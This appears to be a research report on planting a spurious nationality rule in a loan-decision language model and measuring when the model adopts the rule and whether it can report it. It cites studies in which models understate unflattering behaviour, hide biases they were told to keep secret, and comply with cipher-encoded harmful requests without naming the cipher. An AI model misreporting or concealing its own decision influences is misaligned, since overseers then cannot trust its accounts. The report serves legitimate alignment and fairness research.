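*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-2 to test the idea that models favor features they can easily detect. The paper adapted an experiment that Lovering and colleagues had run with supervised fine-tuning in 2021. GPT-2 continued the openings of movie reviews and was rewarded for writing positively when the prompt contained a target feature and negatively when it didn't. A spurious feature usually accompanied the target.

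To measure how *extractable* each feature was, they trained a classifier to detect it and calculated how many bits were needed to transmit the correct labels using the classifier. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. In one task, the spurious feature, a dash at the start of the prompt, took 171 bits, while the target feature, an even number of spaces near the start, took 907.

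The harder the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the more counterexamples GPT-2 needed before it earned high reward on prompts that contained only the spurious feature:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for spurious ÷ bits for target | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
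| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

GPT-2 stopped following the spurious feature at a correlation strength, p, of about 0.99, 0.95 and 0.5. The last figure is the least certain. All the counterexamples contained the spurious feature without the target, so the two features were still correlated at p = 0.5, with a phi coefficient of 0.33. GPT-2's reward also fell sharply on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to write negatively regardless of the prompt, which would mean it dropped the spurious rule without learning the intended one. They also excluded runs that failed to learn a good policy, and their models were very small by current standards.

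Later work has separated some of the causes. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) varies both how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can detect it. Each feature depends on whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones, which is harder to detect in larger groups. When the data contained two such features, a GPT-style model and a simpler network showed similar biases, so the preference for easy features probably isn't specific to language models.

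Reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that the model sometimes produces. If a loan model almost never rejects solvent American applicants, it will rarely receive the reward for doing so, even if it can easily identify an applicant's nationality. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes models beforehand to make a target behavior more or less likely, then compares how reinforcement learning proceeds from each starting point.

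The scoring function can also favor some attributes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied preference models, which are trained to stand in for human judges, and found that surface features such as padding correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. Scoring each loan decision against the label in the file keeps such preferences out of the experiment.

### Plausible rules

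A model can more easily report a rule that sounds like a sensible reason, whether or not it has learned anything about itself. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes a 1977 argument by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people explain their judgments using theories they already hold, so their explanations are accurate when the theory is right but inaccurate when the real influence isn't obvious. A loan model that worked this way would correctly name income whenever it decided by income, but would never name an influence nobody would expect.

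Atkinson and colleagues found that, before they did any training, every Qwen3 model larger than 0.6 billion parameters described its own choices for the fictitious characters better than chance, and larger models did so more accurately. They suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. When they trained the models on randomly drawn preferences instead, even small models learned to choose well, but only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of being able to describe the new preferences.

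Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would behave on questions from nine behavioral tests. When the models could see the exact questions, their predictions correlated with their behavior at only 0.24. When the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The models seemed to be applying a general theory of AI systems and showed no sign of special knowledge about themselves.

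A model could guess nationality without seeing the loan file, so correctly naming nationality is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than correctly naming an odd rule. Tests that plant nationality therefore need a stricter control for guessing.

### Awkward rules

A true answer can be unflattering to the model. On behaviors where a high rate would be harmful, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their predictions about AI agents in general. When the models had only a description of a situation, the correlation between their direct estimates of their own behavior and their actual behavior was 0.04. Asking which of two situations would produce more of the behavior raised the correlation to 0.22. This may be because comparisons are easier to make, but they also don't require a model to state an unflattering rate.

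A model might therefore have a high report threshold for nationality because asking about it tends to prompt a denial, even if the model could name a harmless rule it had learned equally well. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) gives an example from immigration decisions, where the models' answers stressed that gender should not influence the decision but their choices slightly favored women.

An awkward attribute may also raise the adoption threshold, because developers train models not to use protected attributes such as race. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge which urn a chip had come from, using a report of the chip's color. When the prompt didn't describe the person reporting, models ignored the report in only 13% of sessions. When it mentioned a protected attribute, they often discarded the report along with the attribute. A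 loan model that behaved similarly might need more evidence before it started to use nationality.

### Rules that are hard to put into words

An attribute can be easy to name but hard for a model to detect, as "even number of spaces" was for GPT-2. A model may also easily detect a writing style that no short phrase describes.

Research on people suggests that how easily a rule can be named could affect both whether a model adopts it and whether the model can report it. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), pairs of people discussed abstract shapes. They gave shorter descriptions, and listeners made fewer errors, for shapes that different people tended to call by the same name. In *Comparing methods of category learning*, people learned to sort objects more successfully when they could describe the categories with compact verbal rules. Neither result shows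 that language models work the same way, but an attribute with a short, standard name avoids the risk that the rule is hard to name, and it makes the answers easier to grade.

Where the attribute appears in the training data may matter too. Shenoy and colleagues applied their reporting adapter to models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, these models often reported that they complied with harmful requests, but they never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues note that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models were not trained to produce. In the loan file, "Canadian" also appears only in the application and never in the decision. Conditional rules may be even harder for models to report. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reviews research showing that models describe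 their own behavior less well when it depends on a trigger.

### A pretest for the loan file

The researcher can begin with a list of candidates and a rough guess at their properties:

| Candidate attribute | How the model detects it | Plausible reason? | Awkward to admit? | Easy to name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | One word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal tone | Wording throughout | Somewhat | Somewhat | Fairly |
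| Contradictory spending figures | Compares two statements | Yes | No | Yes |
| Color of the applicant's folder | One word | No | No | Yes |

The next step is to measure how much the untrained model already relies on each candidate attribute. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) provide a good template in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven models pairs of loan applications that were meant to differ in one attribute, using up to 2,500 applications per attribute. Formal writing raised approval by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in the two Gemma models, and better English raised it by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved ethnic minority applicants 6 percentage points more often. These figures cover only influences that the models rarely cited in their reasoning, so they are not a full list of what affects a loan decision.

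In the loan example, the researcher could take 1,000 applications, make a Canadian and an American version of each, and ask the untrained model to decide both. Suppose it approves 45 only in the Canadian version and 15 only in the American version. The gap in approval rates is (45 − 15)/1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(45 + 15)/1,000, or 0.8 points. Most of the applications should be borderline, since changing the nationality is unlikely to reverse an obvious decision.

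The applicant's name should stay the same in both versions. *MortarBench* (2026) found that models were more likely to classify a bank deposit as possibly foreign when the sender had a non-English name, by an average of 58 percentage points for personal names. If the names in the loan pairs changed along with the nationalities, the pretest would measure the combined effect of both.

Asking the untrained model for reasons is also worthwhile. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four open models on real mortgage applications, changing whether the property was in a mostly White or a minority neighborhood. When a model denied both versions, it gave more and different reasons for the minority one, even if its decisions showed almost no gap. The reasons can also show which candidate attributes the model would name even without training.

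An attribute with a gap near zero may still be strong. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with typically Black or typically White names. It approved 12 applicants only under the White name and 10 only under the Black name, a difference of 0.13 percentage points. But the model's internal activity still distinguished the two groups, and strengthening that signal could turn approvals into denials. Very light fine-tuning brought out a racial gap in its decisions. Nationality could likewise have no influence on the loan model before training and a strong one soon after.

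The researcher should therefore add a small version of the feature-strength contests. The four candidates and the intended income rule make ten pairs, which would take 20 short training runs if the researcher runs each pair both ways round. Probing, which trains a simple classifier on a frozen model's internal activity, would take less compute. But in the feature-strength study, the probe and fine-tuning rankings had a correlation of only 0.63, so probing could lead the researcher to choose the wrong attribute.

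The results should identify one strong and one weak attribute for the main experiment. Nationality and contradictory spending figures might work, but they differ in awkwardness as well as strength, and either could cause a difference between their report thresholds. Two attributes that differ in strength but are about equally awkward, plausible and easy to name would be better, if the contests reveal such a pair.

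The third choice is an arbitrary rule that a model could not guess from common sense. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices about loans, condos and vacations using randomly generated weights, which the models could then report accurately. For the loan file, the researcher could give every application eight irrelevant two-valued details, such as a blue or green folder and a morning or afternoon appointment, then randomly pick one detail and the value that leads to approval. This gives 16 possible rules, so a model guessing at random would be right one time in 16.

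If the draw picks the folder, the rule depends on a single word, like the nationality rule, and is just as easy to name. If the model adopts both rules at about the same p but names the folder rule at a lower p, the awkwardness of naming nationality is a likely reason for the difference. If it names the nationality rule at a lower p, common sense is probably helping it.

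## Measuring whether the model follows the rule

Each combination of experimental settings produces at least one trained loan model. To find the adoption threshold, the researcher has to score every model on how much its decisions depend on nationality.

### Why ordinary test accuracy is not enough

High accuracy on more data of the same kind cannot show whether a model uses a shortcut, as with the star and moon network. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detectors, makes this point about the usual practice of training on 80% of a dataset and testing on the other 20%. Suppose p = 0.9 and the intended income rule explains every exception. A model that uses only nationality will get 90% of the held-out applications right, but a model that has learned the income rule and makes some arithmetic errors might get the same score.

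One solution is to change the correlation in the test data. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* uses three versions of each test set. The matched version keeps the training correlation, the balanced version removes it and the reversed version turns it around. In the attorney and paralegal task, at a strength of 0.95, a classifier that used only gender would sort 552 of the 582 test biographies correctly in the matched version and 30 in the reversed one. The loan models would score as follows:

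| Loan model | Matched (p = 0.9) | Balanced (p = 0.5) | Reversed (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by nationality | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Decides by income | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Approves everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### Conflict items

Nine in ten applications in the reversed version are conflict items, compared with one in ten in the matched version. A test that contains only conflict items separates the two rules completely, because the nationality model follows the planted rule on every item and the income model follows it on none.

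The loan example has two kinds of conflict item, Canadians who cannot afford the repayments and Americans who can, and the test needs equal numbers of each. A model that approves everyone appears to follow the planted rule on every Canadian item and the intended rule on every American item, so a test with only the Canadian items would give it a perfect score for adopting the planted rule. With equal numbers it scores 50%, but that score could also come from a model that follows nationality half the time. Reporting the two kinds separately distinguishes these models.

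Conflict items require an intended rule, so they don't exist in a file where only nationality predicts the decision. They also can't show that nationality itself, rather than an accidental cue such as a mention of Toronto, caused the decision.

### Paired applications

The second test deals with both problems. The researcher writes a Canadian and an American version of each application, otherwise identical, and compares the model's decisions on the two.

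The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Another uses the *log-odds* of approval, ln[P(approve) / P(reject)], which are zero when the model considers both answers equally likely. The researcher calculates the log-odds for each version, subtracts the American figure from the Canadian one, and averages the differences over all pairs. Here are six invented applications, where the model approves whenever its probability of approval is above 50%:

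| Application | P(approve), Canadian | P(approve), American | Decision changes? | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | No | +1.56 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Yes, favors the Canadian | +1.02 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes, favors the Canadian | +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | No | +1.35 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes, favors the American | −0.16 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.97 | No | +0.42 |

Three of the six decisions change, so the flip rate is 50%. The changes in log-odds sum to 4.59, for a mean of about 0.76, so being Canadian roughly doubles the odds of approval.

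The flip rate counts application 5 as evidence of adoption, although the change went against the planted rule. Subtracting flips against the rule from flips toward it gives a net rate of (2 − 1)/6, or 17 percentage points. The flip rate also misses applications 1 and 4, where nationality had the largest effects, because neither probability crossed 50%.

The two measures can disagree in real models too. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether people in short biographies were professors or nurses. Swapping the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but gender swaps changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. The model was usually too confident for a shift of 0.5 to change its answer. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), which tested how models allocate medical resources between two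 people, the largest average shift in probability came from telling DeepSeek V4 Flash that one of them was a caregiver. This changed only 19% of its decisions, because its probability of choosing that person often started well below 50%.

Adoption is about the model's decisions, so the net flip rate is a more natural basis for an adoption threshold than the log-odds. The log-odds are better for detecting that a model has started to move toward the rule, but they can exaggerate changes in its behavior. For example, raising a probability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds without changing the decision for any applicant.

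### What else could change the decision

A model may change its answer after any edit. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Without the second result, the first would have looked like evidence of bias.

The rewording has to be about as large as the swap, because larger edits change more answers. On one question about treatment, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered words and word fragments rose from 5% to 60%. Swapping "Canadian" for "American" changes one word, so a fair comparison would replace one other word with a synonym. But a synonym can slightly alter the meaning, which would make the test too strict.

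A planted-rule experiment allows a control that an audit of a finished model lacks. The researcher can train models on the same applications at p = 0.5, where nationality carries no information, and test them on the same pairs. Any shift these models show comes from the original model or from the general effects of fine-tuning, and the researcher can subtract it.

If a model shows no effect, asking it directly whether each applicant is Canadian is a useful check. Yang and colleagues did something similar by asking whether the patient was male, and swapping the gender changed at least 87% of the answers. If a loan model passes this check but its decisions stay the same when the nationality is swapped, it can identify the nationality but doesn't use it to decide.

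### Paired testing on a large scale

Arcuschin and colleagues built a pipeline that runs such tests on many attributes to find biases that models don't mention. It grouped the applications by similarity and showed 30 of them to a language model, which suggested attributes that might affect the decision. This model never saw the tested model's answers. Another model wrote two versions of each application for each attribute, and a third removed the 42% of candidate attributes whose versions also differed in other ways.

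The pipeline then used *McNemar's test*, which ignores pairs where the two decisions match, to check whether the remaining pairs lean in one direction more than chance would explain. In the earlier pretest, the model approved 45 applicants only as Canadians and 15 only as Americans. If nationality had no effect, each of these 60 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would then be about 0.00013.

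Testing many attributes makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the pipeline used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of attributes tested. Each model typically had 30 to 190 attributes, so the cutoff fell to between about 0.0016 and 0.0003. The 45 to 15 split would pass even with 190 attributes.

The pipeline tested each attribute on progressively larger samples and stopped early if the evidence was already overwhelming or the attribute had almost no chance of passing. This saved about a third of the computation. The pipeline also dropped attributes that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the responses where its decision changed. This last step uses what the model writes while deciding a case, so it does not measure whether the model can report the rule.

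Arcuschin and colleagues checked the pipeline by telling Gemma 3 27B to favor particular attributes. The pipeline found 85% of the biases that the model was told to keep secret, and got the direction right every time. Across the main tests, the biases it found changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every bias had passed McNemar's test, but only 67% of their 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, probably because the intervals came from the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two separate groups and doesn't use the pairing. A loan experiment should use an interval for paired data.

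A researcher who plants a nationality rule already knows which attribute to test, so they don't need to correct for testing dozens of others. But statistical significance would be a poor criterion for deciding whether a model has adopted the rule. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that 200 pairs can reliably detect a gap of 8.9 percentage points at the 0.05 cutoff, and 1,600 pairs can detect one of 3.1 points. If the adoption threshold were the lowest p with a significant result, adding test applications would lower it without any change in the models. A fixed criterion, such as a net flip rate of 50%, avoids this.

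### How decoding can create a threshold

The adoption threshold also depends on *decoding*, the method for turning the model's probabilities into an answer. The model in the earlier example, which has learned the label frequencies from a file with random exceptions, gives a Canadian a probability p of approval, with log-odds of ln[p/(1 − p)], and gives an American a probability of 1 − p.

| p | Log-odds for a Canadian | Sampled answers that follow the rule | Likeliest answers that follow the rule |
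|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | No preference |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 90% | 100% |

If adopting the rule means following it at least 80% of the time, the threshold correlation strength is 0.8 when answers are sampled and just above 0.5 when the likeliest answer is always used. With the likeliest answer, the curve jumps from no preference to complete adoption, although nothing in the model changes suddenly.

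*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes the same effect in image labeling. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing the most likely category can overstate the majority's share even when the probabilities are accurate. It recommends using the probabilities directly where possible.

Many experiments sample at a *temperature* below 1, which is between plain sampling and always taking the most likely answer. The log-odds are divided by the temperature, so the most likely answer becomes even more likely. At 0.7, the temperature Arcuschin and colleagues used in their tests, the model in the table would follow the rule 64% of the time at p = 0.6 and 96% at p = 0.9.

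Sampling also makes decisions change when the application doesn't. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran sixteen invented patient cases ten times each and found that their main model disagreed with itself in 8.7% of comparisons. For six models, this figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They also showed how such noise enters the flip rate. If a model approves the American version with probability a and the Canadian version with probability c, then

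expected flip rate = ½[2a(1 − a) + 2c(1 − c)] + (c − a)²

The first part is the average rate at which the model gives different decisions on two runs of the same application, and the second is the square of nationality's effect. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the flip rate is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50, so a 10-point preference for Canadians adds only one percentage point. The net flip rate avoids this problem because its expected value is c − a, or 10 points.

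Bellibatlu and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero, which selects the most likely answer, removed the disagreement among a model's own answers in three of the four models they ran on their own computer. A model they reached through a commercial service still gave conflicting answers in about 2% of comparisons. For the loan models, the best approach is to read the probabilities of "approve" and "reject" directly and report what each decoding method would produce. If the model reasons before it decides, those probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so the researcher has to sample several complete answers.

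A model that has memorized its training data may not fit this account. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) describes image classifiers trained until they fitted every label, including those of the 30% of cats that the experimenters had deliberately mislabeled as objects. The classifiers mislabeled roughly 30% of new cats, even though they always gave their most likely answer. A loan model that has memorized its exceptions at p = 0.9 might similarly reject about one in ten new Canadians at temperature zero. This would show up in the individual log-odds, which would be near 2.2 for every Canadian if the model had learned the frequency, but strongly negative for a tenth of them if it was imitating the exceptions.

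### Fitting a curve

The next step is to estimate where adoption crosses the criterion, which will usually be between two of the tested settings. Researchers who study perception have a similar problem when they estimate how bright a light must be before someone sees it. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* uses a logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling, which in the loan experiment becomes

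adoption(p) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + e^(−β(p − α)))

Here γ is the floor, the score when the correlation is too weak to matter, and λ is how far the ceiling falls short of 100%. The curve is halfway between floor and ceiling at p = α, and a larger β makes it steeper.

Suppose the intended rule explains every exception and the researcher trains ten models at each p, with these average results on conflict items:

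| p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict items decided by nationality | 5% | 7% | 20% | 57% | 85% | 89% | 91% |

A least-squares fit gives approximately γ = 0.05, λ = 0.08, α = 0.78 and β = 20. The adoption threshold is about 0.78 if the criterion is following the rule on 50% of conflict items, and 0.87 if it is 80%. If the criterion is 95%, there is no threshold, because the fitted curve never exceeds 92%.

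The ceiling is the hardest part to estimate. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* distinguishes errors that would remain however easy the task became from errors on the easiest items tested. In the loan experiment, p cannot exceed 1, so a score of 91% at p = 1 could be close to the true ceiling, or the curve could still be rising. The flattening between 0.9 and 1 suggests a ceiling, but the fit could not distinguish these possibilities without those last three settings. The floor is easier to estimate because the scores of models trained at p = 0.5 give it almost directly.

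### Uncertainty from seeds and test items

A different set of ten models or a different set of test applications would give a somewhat different threshold, so a confidence interval should include both sources of uncertainty.

Suppose each of the ten models at p = 0.8 is tested on 200 conflict items. Treating the 2,000 responses as independent gives the 57% average a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But responses from the same model tend to be similar. If the ten models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error from the choice of models is 15/√10, or 4.7 points, more than four times as large.

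*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *Multi-Bootstrap* to compare 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT. The method handles both sources of variation. For the loan experiment, the researcher would draw ten models at random from the ten at each p, allowing repeats, draw 200 test items in the same way, refit the curve and record the threshold. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded thresholds form the confidence interval. If a given seed sets the same initial adapter and order of applications at every p, the researcher should draw seeds once per repetition and use them at all settings to preserve the pairing.

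These intervals cover only the variation that comes from changing the seeds. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the experimenters pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned them all on the same task. Only 62 did better than chance on new kinds of input, though the others did equally well on familiar kinds. When the experimenters repeated the fine-tuning of seven models with 14 seeds each, the clearly good and clearly bad ones stayed that way. Ten fine-tuning runs from one base model may therefore give similar thresholds that would not hold for another base model. Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, but they can run part of the sweep on a second model.

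### When runs split into groups

The 57% average at p = 0.8 could come from ten models that each follow nationality on about 57% of conflict items, or from six that follow it on 91% and four that follow it on 6%. In the second case, raising p may increase the chance that a run adopts the rule without much changing how a model behaves once it has adopted it.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found splits like this when they reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and trained it further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, some runs scored close to 0% on a multiple-choice exam because they never learned the answer format, while others scored 25% or more. When the share was 5%, most runs failed to learn the format, and above 20% they all learned it. The split also appeared in the models' losses,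 so scoring answers as right or wrong did not cause it. Even the order of the training examples can produce such a gap. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), two image models were each trained five times from the same starting weights, on the same examples in different orders. One or two of each model's five runs did much worse than the rest on new kinds of image.

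The researcher should therefore plot every run as a separate point. If the runs form two groups, a better adoption threshold is the p at which half the runs pass the criterion. Estimating this threshold takes many runs, because six successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Around 100 runs would narrow the uncertainty to roughly 10 percentage points either way, so extra seeds are most useful close to the threshold.

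Some runs may follow neither rule. In the feature-strength study, about 40% of fine-tuning runs collapsed when the two features were closely matched, giving nearly every passage the same label with high confidence. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model learned. These results were at p = 1, but nationality and income may be similarly matched near the adoption threshold, where collapsed runs would distort the estimate most.

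A collapsed loan model scores 50% on a balanced set of conflict items and has a flip rate of zero. Including it in the average pulls the curve toward 50%, while dropping it without saying so hides the training failure. Such a model is easy to spot because its approval rate is close to 0% or 100%. For each p, the write-up should report the shares of runs that followed nationality, followed income, and collapsed, and list any mixed cases separately.

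## How strong the correlation must be before models follow it

Published sweeps don't show a single correlation strength at which language models start to follow a planted rule. The sweeps are also hard to compare because their percentages measure different things. A "50%" file has no correlation in one paper and a fairly strong one in another.

### Three sweeps, three percentages

Han and colleagues varied p, as defined in this report, from 50% to 100% in an experiment on toxic comments, where mentions of identity groups tended to accompany toxicity. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

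They tested each model on 200 comments that obeyed the pattern and 200 that broke it. For the comments that a model labeled correctly, they made two kinds of rewrite. One changed the meaning enough to change the right answer, and the other changed only the wording. They then calculated

dependence on meaning = share of answers that changed with the meaning − share that changed with the wording alone

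A model that classified every comment by its meaning would score 1. A model that classified comments only by identity group would score about 0 if both rewrites kept the group's name. As p rose, the models' accuracy on comments that fit the pattern stayed high, but this score fell. This is good evidence that reliance on the pattern grows with p, but it doesn't give an adoption threshold, because a model can become less sensitive to meaning without starting to classify by identity group.

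Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted a much simpler pattern. They inserted a date, a country name or an HTML tag into some of the texts in one class and none of the texts in the others, then trained LoRA adapters to classify the texts. Their levels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% are shares of that one class. Suppose there are two classes of equal size and a fraction f of the first contains the insert. The rule "insert means first class, no insert means second class" then gets all of the second class right and a fraction f of the first:

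p = ½ + f/2

Their 50% therefore corresponds to p = 0.75. In the loan file, half of the approved applications would say "Canadian" and no other application would mention a nationality. Because all the exceptions are approved applications, the word provides 0.31 bits of information about the decision instead of 0.19.

At 100% correlation, the models followed the insert almost completely. When the researchers added a date to all 25,000 test texts, a model trained without a planted pattern put 14,003 of them in class 0. A model trained with dates only in class 0 put 24,686 there, and one trained with dates only in class 1 put 512 there.

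At lower levels, Mateos Salles and colleagues compared accuracy on test texts that had the same inserts as the training data with accuracy on clean texts. In a 22-million-parameter model trained on movie reviews, the gap grew with the share of reviews that contained the insert. The gap also varied with the adapter's rank and the type of insert. When 50% of reviews contained one country name each, a 335-million-parameter model had a gap of 0.7 percentage points with a rank-1 adapter and 3.0 points with a rank-64 adapter. With a date instead, the gaps were 4.2 and 3.6 points.

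Training length mattered too. When dates made up 10% of the text in half of one class, the 22-million-parameter model's gap at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. A gap remained, so the paper is right to conclude that longer training doesn't solve the problem. But if the threshold had been a gap of 10 points, the model would have counted as following the correlation after 500 steps but not after 30,000.

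A model can rely on the insert and still show only a small gap. If it classifies 95% of clean reviews correctly, the insert can raise its accuracy by at most 5 points, even if the model ignores everything else in the reviews that contain it. In similar tests, the gap was less than 1 point for Llama 3 8B and 12.3 points for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, but these figures alone cannot show which model relied more on the dates.

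Shuieh and colleagues compared three ways of training Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters: imitation, *direct preference optimization* (DPO) and *KTO*. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. KTO learns from answers marked as good or bad. They used each method to train each size of model on nine datasets, each at 10% and 90% spuriousness, for a total of 162 trained models.

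These percentages are shares of training pairs in which only the correct answer contains the irrelevant feature, such as a date. If the other pairs contain no dates and each answer counts as one example, the formula above gives p = 0.55 and p = 0.95. This conversion makes sense only for DPO and KTO, because imitation uses only the correct answers. Its training data show how often those answers contain dates but include no wrong answers without them.

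| Sweep | Published levels | p across the whole file | p where the attribute appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 50%, 70%, 90%, 100% | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | About the same |
| Mateos Salles and colleagues | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.625, 0.75, 0.875, 1 | Always 1 |
| Shuieh and colleagues (DPO and KTO) | 10%, 90% | 0.55, 0.95 | Always 1 |

Raising the spuriousness from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy. On most tasks that involved answering questions about a document, imitation scored about 0.40 to 0.48 and the preference methods about 0.30 to 0.34. On arithmetic problems, DPO and KTO did better than imitation at both levels, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly at 90%. The largest drop came in a task where the affected pairs trained the model to reply "no answer", which is unsurprising because a model that learned this well would stop answering questions.

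These accuracies don't measure adoption, because a model could learn to put a pointless date in every answer and still answer correctly. The feature-strength study, which ran contests between pairs of features, compared imitation and DPO more directly at p = 1. It trained models to behave differently on two kinds of text, then checked which feature controlled the behavior. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the behavior always followed the feature that had won the labeling contest, imitation scored 0.81 and DPO 0.80. These pairs had a clear winner, so the training method could still matter when two features are closely matched.

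### Counting counterexamples

The feature-strength study also gives good reason to doubt that any percentage is universal. The researchers began with files in which two features always agreed, then added texts in which they disagreed and labeled these by the weaker feature. In the loan file, this would mean adding approved Americans who can afford the repayments and rejected Canadians who can't. How far the model moved toward the weaker feature depended on the number of these counterexamples, not their share of the file.

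Suppose that 100 counterexamples are enough to stop a loan model from following nationality, whatever the size of the file. The adoption threshold would then be

p = 1 − 100/N

The threshold correlation is 0.9 for a file of 1,000 applications, 0.99 for 10,000 and 0.999 for 100,000. Researchers who each used one of these files would therefore report different thresholds for the same model and rule.

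One possible explanation is that a model soon becomes confident about the examples that obey the stronger feature. Confident, correct answers produce very small updates, so adding more of these examples changes little, while each counterexample keeps producing a large update until the model gets it right. If so, the result should depend on how often the model sees each counterexample. With a fixed number of steps, the model sees each one less often as the file grows, so the number of counterexamples might no longer predict the outcome.

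### Adding a third combination

In another experiment, the researchers added a new group of examples in which the two features disagreed. In the loan file, the original training data would contain solvent Canadians, whom the bank approves, and insolvent Americans, whom it rejects. The new group would be solvent Americans, whom the bank also approves. The researchers would then test whether the model rejects insolvent Canadians, the only one of the four combinations missing from training.

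Across all 663 pairs of features, adding the third combination moved nearly every model toward the weaker feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. The models classified the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases. They failed systematically when the stronger feature's advantage was more than about 12.7 nats, or odds of roughly 330,000 to 1. This threshold is consistent with the size of the shift, since a shift smaller than the original advantage can't reverse the result.

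Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. The competing feature also mattered, since the third combination barely changed the model's behavior when that feature was leetspeak.

If the three groups are the same size, nationality agrees with only two thirds of the labels, so p is about 0.67. A model could still get the fourth combination wrong, because the three groups also fit the rule "approve anyone who is Canadian or solvent". That rule makes no mistakes in training but wrongly approves insolvent Canadians, so a failure on the fourth combination doesn't prove that the model decides by nationality alone. To exclude the "Canadian or solvent" rule, the researcher should include both kinds of counterexample.

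### Larger models and imperfect labels

The researchers ran the counterexample experiments on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the contests with the 27-billion-parameter model, all the safety-related features were stronger, not just harmful advice. This should narrow the gaps that a third combination has to overcome, so adding one may repair more pairs in larger models. But the contests used p = 1, so they don't show how many counterexamples a larger model needs.

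Larger models can still take shortcuts. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact, such as the country a place is in, always came with the same sentence structure, so p was again 1. They then asked for the facts using a structure that belonged to a different type. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the instruction-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, from 0.92 to 0.51 at 7 billion and from 0.94 to 0.40 at 13 billion.

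Labeling errors could make the share of counterexamples matter again. Suppose a file of 10,000 loans contains 100 genuine counterexamples to the nationality rule, and a clerk records 1% of decisions wrongly. The errors create about 99 new exceptions and cancel one of the genuine ones, leaving 198, and income explains half of them. In a file of 100,000 loans with the same 100 counterexamples, the errors create about 999 new exceptions, and income explains only about one exception in eleven.

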